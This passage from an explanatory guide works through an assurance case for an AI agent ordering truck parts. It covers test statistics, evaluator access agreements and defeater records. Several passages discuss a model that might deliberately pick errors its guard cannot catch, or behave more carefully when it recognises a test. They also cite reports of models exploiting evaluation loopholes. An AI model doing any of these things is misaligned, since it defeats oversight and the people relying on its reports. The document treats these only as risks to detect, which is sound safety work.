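Two developers have since let evaluators work more closely with their staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to get access similar to an employee's. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

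In METR's first large assessment under such terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and said the evidence might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it described the important redactions. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

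In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let each organisation see what its assessment needs. This may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

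Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether the models do so in demanding tests or have tried to inside OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

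METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. These assessments partly address the complaint that frontier safety cases begin too late, because they cover training and internal use, but none of them covers whether a model can tell one brake part from another.

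### What the depot can use

| Document | What the depot could take from it | Under which conditions | What it never covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability case | A reason to think the model could not carry out a particular kind of deliberate harm | The version, tools and oversight match those in the case, and no open defeater applies at the depot | Ordinary mistakes; harm below the case's threshold |
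| System card | Known weaknesses to include in the depot's own tests | The card describes the version the depot uses | Error rates with the depot's catalogue and tools |
| Risk report | The developer's reasons for thinking a catastrophe unlikely | The integrator cites a dated version and any outside review | Wrong dispatches; late parts |
| Embedded evaluator's report | An outside check on specific claims by the developer | The findings apply to the depot's version, and the evaluator explains any important redactions | Anything outside the agreed scope, including the depot's use |
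| Component safety case, if a developer writes one | Ways the model fails, and conditions for using it | The depot meets every condition or records the gap | The depot's guard, stock data, storeroom and clerks |

The developer's evidence could support the assumption, in the depot's calculation, that the model isn't trying to get past the guard. The integrator estimated that the guard misses 5% of the agent's wrong orders when the stock data is accurate. That figure comes from ordinary errors, such as picking a part for the wrong type of truck. A model that wanted to send wrong parts could choose only those that break no written rule, and the guard might then miss nearly all of them.

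The depot can't establish this by testing, because such a model might behave well during the tests. The integrator could instead cite the developer's safety case and an evaluator's report on the same version. It should record the support as weak if the evidence resembles DeepMind's, and reassess it whenever the version changes. The risk owner can then decide whether weak support is enough for orders of brake parts, or whether clerks should keep handling those orders.

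## Testing the agent and saying what the results prove

The developer's safety case may help the depot judge whether the model would deliberately send wrong parts. The integrator has to test the agent on the depot's own requests to find out how often it makes ordinary mistakes. The depot's calculation assumes that the agent makes at most one error per 1,000 requests, and that the guard misses at most 5% of those errors when the stock data is accurate.

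### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the agent's true error rate is p, and each test is an independent, random sample of the work it will do. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is very small, an agent with error rate p would be unlikely to produce a clean run, and a worse agent even less likely. After n tests without an error, a tester can therefore claim with confidence 1 − α that the error rate is below p, provided that

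(1 − p)^n ≤ α

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. If p is 1 in 1,000, the smallest n that satisfies the condition is 2,995, and a handy approximation for other rates is 3 divided by p. If the agent makes one error during the tests, the tester must add the chance of exactly one error:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ α

This raises the number of tests to about 4,740. The same formulas apply to the guard, with planted errors as the tests.

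| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| The guard misses at most 5% of errors | 59 | 93 |
| The agent makes at most 1 error per 1,000 requests | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| The whole system makes at most 1 wrong dispatch per 10,000 requests | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

At 200 requests a day, 2,995 tests would take 15 days and 29,956 would take 150. The guard therefore saves a lot of testing, because the agent itself has to meet only the looser limit. But the 59 planted errors have to resemble the errors the agent really makes. Engineers tend to plant errors they have already thought of, and the guard's rules probably cover those. Errors the agent made in earlier trials would be better to plant.

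Even an agent that averages one error per 2,000 requests, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without an error. The integrator may therefore prefer to plan for 4,740 tests and allow one error. It should not extend a 2,995-test plan to 4,740 after seeing an error, because an agent with exactly the permitted error rate would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If engineers respond to an error by changing the agent's instructions, they have a new configuration and must restart the count from zero.

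### Why repeated runs count for less

The integrator could write 300 scenarios and run each one ten times to get 3,000 tests. A language model can respond differently each time, so the repeats have some value. But runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the agent misjudges the truck with the new winch once, it will probably do so again.

Let ρ be the correlation between runs of the same scenario, which is 0 if the repeats are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With m runs of each scenario, an approximate formula for the number of independent tests they are worth is

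total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as only 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545, independent tests. If there are no errors, the result then supports a limit of about 5.5 errors per 1,000 instead of 1. No number of repeats would make the 300 scenarios count as more than 600 tests, whereas 3,000 unrelated scenarios run once each would count as 3,000.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran several agents up to 64 times per question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. A high correlation means an agent is consistent, so repeats add the least information for the most predictable agents. The paper also reports that when results vary much more between tasks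 than between repeats, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each, although both take 400 runs.

Treating repeated attempts at a task as new tasks can make a result look far more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. When they counted the 400 attempts as independent, the standard error was 2.9 times too small.

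The measured correlations come from agents that failed often, and rare errors may behave differently. If a depot trial produced no errors, the integrator couldn't estimate how correlated errors are. The cautious choice is to count each scenario once, so 300 clean scenarios would give a limit of about 10 errors per 1,000. Different scenarios can also be related, for example if the integrator writes them all from the same page of the catalogue.

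### How consistent agents are

Repeated runs do show whether an agent is consistent. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Another model played the customer. A run passed only if the company's records ended in exactly the right state, with nothing missing and nothing extra. These are four of the results:

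| Model | Runs that passed | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks failed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt and more than twice as many that it failed on every attempt. Testing each kind of request a few times would reveal most fixed weaknesses like these, and the depot could send those requests to clerks. But any weakness that the tests missed would produce the runs of wrong dispatches that worry the risk owner. An agent with scattered failures would spread its errors out, but the integrator would find it much harder to predict which requests to exclude.

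None of these models came close to succeeding 999 times in 1,000. The comparison with the depot is loose, because Li and colleagues counted every failure to produce the right result, including system errors and mistakes that the depot would find only annoying. Still, the integrator has no reason to assume an error rate of one in 1,000 until its own tests support it.

An earlier study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found less consistency. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. These scores remained low, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The results of Li and colleagues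 suggest that some later models are more consistent, since GPT-6 Astra had the same outcome all 20 times on about 75% of tasks, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each task without changing its meaning. Some models did noticeably worse on the reworded tasks, even though most handled deliberately introduced tool faults well. Mechanics word their requests in many ways, so the depot's tests should use their actual messages rather than an engineer's tidied versions.

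Consistency also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, includes a group of 18 tasks that 13 agents each attempted three times. Eleven of the agents did not make every decision correctly in all three attempts at even one task, and the best agent did so on two. An average over all of a depot's requests could hide a similar group of tasks.

### Long tasks and recovery from errors

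If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete about 82% (0.99^20) of 20-step tasks without an error. To make no more than one error per 1,000 orders, an agent that takes 20 steps per order could make no more than one error per 20,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that any error ruins the task, but agents can notice and correct errors. If the agent corrected nine in ten errors, the share of successful tasks would rise from 82% to about 98%. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 averaged about ten tool calls and about 1.7 tool error messages per run. It still completed two-thirds of the runs, so it must often have recovered from errors.

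Recovery remains a weakness, however. Li and colleagues attributed 96% of Opus 5's failed runs to tool errors, unmet preconditions or unsuccessful searches from which it didn't recover. That share may be too high, because they chose this category whenever it fitted a run, even if another did too. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also says that leading systems have difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

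Attempts to recover can also cause harm. If the depot's inventory tool reported that a brake part was out of stock, the agent might order a similar part that doesn't fit. The integrator should therefore test complete orders, from request to booking, and include out-of-stock parts, timeouts and rejected part numbers. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps could overestimate or underestimate the success rate for the whole order.

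### When the tests don't match the work

For statistical testing, Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to select tests at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system, reproduce its real environment and judge every result correctly. Suppose 2% of the depot's requests concern modified vehicles, and the agent gets one in ten of those wrong. These mistakes alone would cause two errors per 1,000 requests, but a test set without modified vehicles would never reveal them. Milletarì and Kundu likewise point out that repeated attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

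The best source of representative tests is the depot's own work. For 15 days, the integrator could give the agent a copy of every live request while the clerks continue to place the real orders. This would supply about 3,000 requests in the mechanics' own words. But the agent's orders would not affect the stock, so the trial would miss failures that arise when an early mistake changes what the agent reads later. The integrator therefore also needs a simulated depot where the agent's orders change the stock.

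The zero-failure formula doesn't apply to an adversary, because an adversary doesn't choose requests at random. If one wording in 100,000 made the agent order the wrong part, 2,995 random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time. Testers should still try to attack the agent, because they may find weaknesses to fix, but they can't convert 500 failed attacks into a failure rate for attacks they didn't think of. For planted text, the argument has to depend mainly on the agent's narrow permissions and the guard.

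Automated graders can also make mistakes. If a grader detects only a share s of the errors, the true limit on the error rate is the apparent limit divided by s. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs and found that 67% would have passed a simple grader that checks only that the agent finished properly, changed a record and received no error message at the end. If the depot's grader missed errors at that rate, 2,995 tests with no detected errors would support a limit of about three errors per 1,000 instead of one.

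The answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 customer-service tasks because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. At the depot, two experienced storeroom workers could independently write down the right part for each test request. The integrator could also check the grader with planted errors, as it does with the guard.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the depot's model were more careful during tests, more of the same tests would not reveal the problem, because they would all measure the more careful behaviour. Copies of live requests are harder to recognise as tests. Comparing the trial's error rate with audits of real consignments might later reveal a difference, but this would take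 a long time because the errors are so rare.

### What testing alone cannot reach

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that measuring the reliability of such software statistically would take an impractical amount of testing. Extrapolating from the fall in failure rates as engineers fix faults doesn't solve the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of airliners, whose critical systems may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or over a century with 1,000 copies running continuously.

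Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the limit another way. After n tests without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n without a failure is only about 50%. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, the exact chance is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

Past success therefore supports a prediction about roughly the same amount of future work, but not much more. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

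The depot's target is modest too. Even the whole-system test of 29,956 requests is feasible if the same version of the model stays in service long enough. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, wrote that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore warns that a team that could measure it but only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. This matters under ALARP because the depot needs some idea of how many wrong dispatches remain to judge whether a barcode check is worth its cost.

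Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of testing by using what engineers already know. An assessor starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before testing, and updates it with the results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, though. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor considers every prior that fits the available evidence and reports the least favourable answer.

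The depot's guard is a good candidate. Suppose engineers have examined its short program and are 95% sure that it has no faults. Let q be that probability, and x the unknown failure rate if it does have faults. After n uses without a failure, the chance that it survives another m is

(q + (1 − q)(1 − x)^(n + m)) / (q + (1 − q)(1 − x)^n)

The assessor doesn't know x, so they use the value that makes the result smallest. With q at 95%, the chance of another n uses without a failure is at least 98.7%, and the chance of another 10n is at least 96%. Without the prior evidence, the figures would be about 50% and 9%. Most of the improvement comes from the engineers' examination, so it is justified only if they have good reasons for being 95% sure. The calculation also doesn't cover the possibility that a faultless program applies a wrong rule.

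The method helps much less with the model, because nobody can examine it and be 95% sure that it never picks the wrong part. If that confidence (q) were only 10%, the guaranteed chance of another n uses without a failure would be 48%, about the same as with no prior evidence.

Weak prior evidence can even make testing pointless. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which a cautious assessor becomes less confident as clean results accumulate. This can happen when the tests may be correlated and the prior evidence doesn't rule out a system slightly worse than the limit. Such a system could also produce a long clean run, so the most cautious reading of each further success is that the system is good but still slightly worse than the limit.

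Bloomfield and Rushby also describe "bootstrapping", in which operators claim only enough reliability for the next period of use, then use the experience from that period to support a claim about a longer one. The depot could start by using the agent only for low-risk parts for a month. Philip Koopman objects that early users face a greater risk when the first claim depends only on testing and experience. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the method is sound if engineers have good prior reasons for confidence. The depot has such reasons for its guard but not for its model, so clerks should keep checking every safety-critical order during the early periods.

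### Combining different kinds of evidence

The depot's case will contain test results, attack trials, an engineering examination of the guard, expert judgements and the developer's documents. Nobody can sensibly average these into a single score. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives some stricter rules:

- To limit the chance that any of several failures occurs, add their separate limits. Also add the chances that each limit is wrong. This works even if the failures are related.
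- A rule that software enforces on every action adds no risk, as long as no action can bypass the software.
- A clean result on a fixed set of tests adds nothing to a claim about live work unless somebody argues that the set represents that work.
- Results from attack tests apply only to attacks like those tested.
- Two checks that learned from the same labels count as one source of evidence.

The first rule raises the depot's test numbers. If the integrator is 95% confident in the agent's error rate and 95% confident in the guard's, each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the integrator can be only 90% confident in both. To be 95% confident in both, it needs 97.5% confidence in each, which raises the number of clean requests required from 2,995 to 3,688 and the number of caught errors from 59 to 72. The assumption that only 2% of errors have a shared cause has no confidence level,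 because it depends mainly on an argument about the design. The integrator should state that assumption next to the result and not include it in the 95%.

Small remaining risks can take the most work to measure. To show with 95% confidence that storeroom workers put the wrong part in the box no more than 0.2 times per 10,000 orders, the integrator would have to inspect about 150,000 boxes without finding a mistake, which is two years' work. A barcode check that stops mismatched boxes would be a more practical basis for the claim.

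### What the agent's logs can settle

A log of everything an agent read and did can reveal problems that are not visible in its final result. Huang examined logs of 456 runs in which an AI agent provided telephone customers with technical support, attempting each of 114 tasks four times. The benchmark's grader, which looked at outcomes, failed 231 runs. A program that checked the logs against 19 written rules found problems in many others, and two further checks brought the total to 407.

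One rule forbade the agent to restore a phone line after it had seen that the customer's contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark's grader marked 22 of those 30 runs as successes. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes of data, told the customer so, and then charged the customer $2 for more data. This broke no written rule, but the agent's own information contradicted its reason for the sale. A depot agent could read that a truck has the later type of brake and still order the earlier type.

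For each requirement, Huang records which version of the system it concerns, when it applies and what evidence would be enough. The requirement then gets one of three labels. It is "established" if the evidence is enough, "addressed but not established" if a method could settle it but has not yet done so, and "unaddressed" if no available method can. Partway through its trial, the depot's record might look like this:

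| Requirement | Evidence so far | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Every lithium battery has a declaration | The guard checks every order | Established, if no order can bypass the guard |
| The agent makes at most 1 error per 1,000 requests | 1,500 clean tests | Addressed but not established |
| The agent never orders from stock data over an hour old | Logged time stamps, with two breaches | Addressed but not established |
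| The maintenance record matches the truck | None, because no log records which brakes the truck has | Unaddressed |
| No delivery note gives a driver a dangerous instruction | None, because nobody has written a check | Unaddressed |

More test runs could settle the second requirement, but settling the fourth requires new information, such as a photograph of the truck's brakes. The agent has already violated the third requirement, so meeting it requires a change to the system. If engineers add a guard that blocks orders based on old data, they can show that the new version meets this requirement, but the earlier tests don't show how that version behaves after the guard blocks an order.

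Logs that show no failures are also limited as evidence. One of Huang's rules applied in all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. Because each task had four related runs, Huang counts 114 tests instead of 456, which raises the 95% upper limit on the breach rate from 0.66% to 2.6%. The 49 runs in which no check found a problem may still contain failures that nobody was looking for.

Huang tested the method on one older model doing one kind of work, with simplified versions of some checks, so the error counts are weak evidence about current agents. The labels are more useful to the depot than the counts. But the labels cover only written requirements, so the integrator should add a row for every constraint from its STPA, including those it doesn't yet know how to check.

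## Putting the case together and trying to break it

The integrator now has a main claim, a design and some test results. The assurance case has to connect them so that a reader can see what supports each claim and what the depot is accepting without evidence.

### The spare-parts case as a tree

In this first draft, each line supports the line it is indented under:

- Main claim: Configuration 1 makes at most 1 wrong dispatch per 10,000 routine requests, within its operating limits and authority (95% confidence).
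  - Claim 1: The agent makes at most 1 error per 1,000 requests.
    - Evidence: 3,000 test runs without an error
    - Assumption: the tests resemble the mechanics' real requests
  - Claim 2: When the stock data is accurate, the guard misses at most 5% of those errors.
    - Evidence: 59 planted errors, all caught
    - Assumption: the planted errors resemble the agent's own
    - Assumption: the model is not trying to get past the guard
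  - Claim 3: At most 2% of the agent's errors share a cause with the guard's.
    - Evidence: a design review that traced where the agent and the guard get their information
    - Assumption: staff count the shelves without looking at the stock feed
  - Claim 4: Every order passes through the guard.
    - Evidence: the list of permissions; testers' failed attempts to order another way
  - Claim 5: All other causes add at most 0.31 wrong dispatches per 10,000 requests.
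    - Evidence: none yet
  - Claim 6: The depot is running Configuration 1.
    - Evidence: the version name in each reply; old requests repeated every morning
    - Assumption: the provider does not change the model behind that name

Claim 5 covers outdated maintenance records and storeroom workers who pick up the wrong box. The claims about filling requests on time and behaviour outside the operating limits need their own trees.

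### What the figures add up to

Claims 1 to 3 together give the 0.69 wrong dispatches per 10,000 requests calculated earlier, and the 0.31 allowed by Claim 5 brings the total exactly to the threshold.

However, Claims 1 and 2 jointly hold with only 90% confidence, and the main claim requires 95%, so the depot still needs the longer tests of 3,688 clean requests and 72 caught errors.

The 0.69 has no confidence level because the 2% in Claim 3 comes from a design review. To be 95% confident in the 2%, engineers would have to trace 149 of the agent's errors and find no shared cause in any. At one error per 1,000 requests, that would take about two years of live work, but the claim expires after six months. The integrator can therefore claim at least 90% confidence that the agent and guard let through no more than 0.69 wrong dispatches per 10,000 only by assuming that no more than 2% of errors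 share a cause.

Even that depends on the test report. Suppose a reviewer finds that the 3,000 runs came from 300 scenarios repeated ten times each. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, they count as about 545 independent tests, and the lowest limit they support is 5.5 errors per 1,000. The agent might then make as many as 55 errors per 10,000 requests. The guard would miss the 1.1 that share a cause and 5% of the other 53.9, so about 3.8 wrong dispatches would get through.

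This is nearly four times the threshold and almost twice the human desk's rate. The agent's true rate may be lower, but the evidence can't rule out one this high. A better guard wouldn't make the claim hold, because the 1.1 errors with a shared cause already exceed the threshold of 1.

### How Assurance 2.0 examines an argument

A reviewer is more likely to find such a flaw if the argument states what each step depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby designed their method, Assurance 2.0, to make writers do this. Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step, which reduces the number of ways to build an argument and makes it easier to check:

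- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "dependable" becomes a limit on wrong dispatches.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as errors that share a cause and errors that don't.
- Calculation works out a figure from other claims, as with the 0.69.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a record to a claim about what somebody measured, such as "3,000 runs finished without an error".
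- Substitution replaces one claim with another, such as "the agent makes at most 1 error per 1,000 requests".

Each step should be deductive where possible, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. This often requires an extra "side-claim". For the depot's substitution step, the side-claim would be that the tests are independent and represent live work. An integrator who had to write that down and support it would probably have noticed the repeated scenarios.

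Some steps can't be deductive. No number of passed tests can prove an error rate, so Claim 1 will always involve some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the integrator mark such steps as inductive and take special care with them.

They also say a case should be accepted only if it is indefeasible, meaning that the assessor cannot conceive of any credible new information that would change the judgement. A short guard program might meet this high standard, but Claim 1 probably could not, because the next catalogue update might contain an entry that misleads the model.

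For evidence, they recommend confirmation measures like the one applied earlier to Tim's driving record. Another, which they attribute to Good, is

log (P(e | c) / P(e | not c))

where c is again the claim and e the evidence. Compare an agent that makes one error per 2,000 requests with one that makes one per 200. In 3,000 independent tests, the better agent would be about 760,000 times as likely to finish without an error. If the runs count as only 545 tests, it would be about 12 times as likely. In base-10 logarithms, the measure falls from 5.9 to 1.1, although the test report still says "3,000 runs, no errors".

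A risk owner might want a single number for confidence in the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby say the available methods for calculating that number are fairly weak. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) say they know of little evidence that any proposed technique would give engineers trustworthy results. Supporters of a technique usually present an example with a plausible-looking answer instead of testing the technique in an experiment or on past cases.

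In Assurance 2.0, assessors instead consider the logic, the probabilities, the challenges to the case and the remaining risks separately. They then write a short "sentencing statement" telling users why they trust the system and under what conditions. At the depot, this statement could be half a page, short enough that a storeroom supervisor would read it.

### Recording and answering each doubt

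A defeater, like a claim, can have its own supporting argument. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk before they finish. Refuted defeaters stay on file, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

The order in which reviewers work can affect which doubts they raise. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team later brainstormed counter-cases, which are arguments for an opposing claim, and developed the three most promising. At the depot, a reviewer could try to argue that the agent will send out more wrong parts than the clerks do. Doing so could reveal a weakness that someone checking the original argument line by line would miss.

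Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording each doubt. They based it on a survey of 46 papers and on their own experience of writing safety cases. Many defeaters in the literature, they found, amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to fix. A card asks what the problem is, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, and how the team will respond. The depot's card for the repeated tests might look like this:

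| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification | Defeater 1, version 1; type: evidence; status: open |
| What | The 3,000 runs behind Claim 1 are 300 scenarios run ten times each |
| Why | They support a limit of 5.5 errors per 1,000, not 1, so the main claim fails |
| Who | A statistician from outside the project, with the integrator's tester |
| When | Found before service; will recur if testers repeat scenarios after an update |
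| Where | The agent's test report, for every type of part |
| How | Test 3,688 different live requests while clerks place the real orders; very rare requests may still be missing |

In one published example, a small drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument depended on the sensors compensating for one another's errors. But when they were poorly calibrated, combining them amplified the errors they shared. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it isn't available on every model of drone, so the problem is still listed as "open".

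A completed card can have flaws, so a reviewer should question the cards as well as the case. For example, the drone card describes delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, without explaining how.

The rest of the depot's review could fit in a log, with a full card behind each line:

| Doubt | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims at 95% give only 90% together | 3,688 clean requests and 72 caught errors | Open until the tests finish |
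| Nobody has measured the 2% | Trace every error the agent makes in trials and service | Residual, if the risk owner accepts it |
| Engineers invented the planted errors | Plant errors that the agent made in earlier trials | Open until the guard passes again |
| The maintenance record shows the wrong brakes | Mechanics read the type off the truck | Open until somebody checks that they do |
| A storeroom worker picks up the wrong box | A barcode check at the loading bay | Mitigated once installed, except for wrongly labelled boxes |
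| The model deliberately chooses errors the guard can't catch | Weak support from the developer's safety case; clerks approve brake orders | Residual, if the risk owner accepts it |
| The agent could buy parts | Its login has no such permission, and testers failed to get round this | Refuted |

Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones so that the case looks thoroughly tested. The depot's log would look better if the integrator added 20 easy doubts like the last one. The number of resolved defeaters is therefore a poor measure of a case's quality, and someone outside the team should be able to add entries. Gohar and colleagues haven't yet studied how engineers use the cards in practice.

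### What the risk owner can do

The case doesn't support its main claim, so the risk owner can't approve it as written. They could send it back for better tests. The depot would need 19 days to copy 3,688 different live requests to the agent, and longer if the test is to allow for an error.

Another option is to approve only the restricted use described earlier, in which clerks still handle the 60 daily requests for safety-critical parts and dangerous goods.

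The risk owner could also accept the limit of 3.8 wrong dispatches per 10,000. This would be hard to justify, because the evidence does not rule out an error rate almost twice that of the clerks. It might be defensible if the depot were about to lose its clerks, but the risk owner would have to record that reason and have authority over the risk to drivers. The last option is to keep the agent out of service.

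The first two options work well together. While the agent handles ordinary parts, it can also receive copies of the other 60 requests, so the integrator can compare its choices with the clerks'. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices, and whether the organisation could recover. If the depot starts with ordinary parts, the harm is mostly late deliveries and wasted trips.

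### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe inside a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the company QinetiQ in an independent role. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and essentially a paperwork exercise.

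In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) later described what went wrong. The manufacturer took four years over the case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system where the fuel and the hot pipes were close together.

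The safety case was built on the belief that the aircraft was safe, which decades of flying seemed to support. The depot could make the same mistake with Claim 5. An integrator who was sure that storerooms rarely mix up boxes might write "covered by existing procedures" under the claim, and the tree would look complete. A mechanic or a storeroom worker could have told the integrator how often those procedures fail.

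Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving operators a major role. If the depot's integrator is a contractor, the depot can't write the case entirely in-house. It can still have a mechanic, a clerk and a storeroom worker go through the tree before anyone signs it.

Haddon-Cave also criticised audits that examine process rather than substance. A railway inspector had told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening in practice. At the depot, an assessor should watch somebody pack a crate as well as read the packing procedure.

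For all this, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The inquiry's recommendation was to reform them, not to abolish them.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA, goes further. She began studying safety cases while advising the American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were suggesting them as a solution. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) sets out her objections to making them a basis for regulation. Her summary of these objections, in a 2014 mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes*, begins with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is.

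In the same discussion, Leveson argued that a prescribed process avoids the problem. A company that must carry out a fixed list of analyses doesn't choose what to show the regulator, so it can't leave out the unfavourable results.

Another engineer, Ladkin, disputed the charge in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. Ladkin had seen assessors work the same way whether they were judging safety cases or certifying civil aircraft equipment, and some companies presented the same material for the same equipment under both systems. Ladkin saw no systematic bias among these assessors. This is one person's experience, and it concerns the people who judge the cases more than the people who write them.

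Ladkin also pointed out that rules can create biases. One industrial standard's requirements for declaring software "proven in use" are so weak that a company could meet them without having good evidence. A prescribed process also requires someone to know what to prescribe, and there is no established list of analyses for an agent that orders brake parts.

Leveson is still right that confirmation bias is a danger. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case without it. Bloomfield and Rushby count confirmation bias and complacency as the main hazards in assurance, and use defeaters and counter-cases to combat them. The depot could also follow Leveson and require certain analyses, such as STPA and a trial with live requests, regardless of what the integrator would prefer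 to present.

### How thin the evidence is

Researchers have done little to settle the dispute. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) report that the main review of the method's effectiveness relied on published papers and interviews with practitioners. They consider reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes. They reject the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias deserves serious attention.

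Better evidence would be hard to gather because few safety cases are public, and no company wants to pay for assuring the same system twice to compare two methods. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that practice varies so much between industries that it is hard to tell which part of a safety case, or of the culture around it, made the difference.

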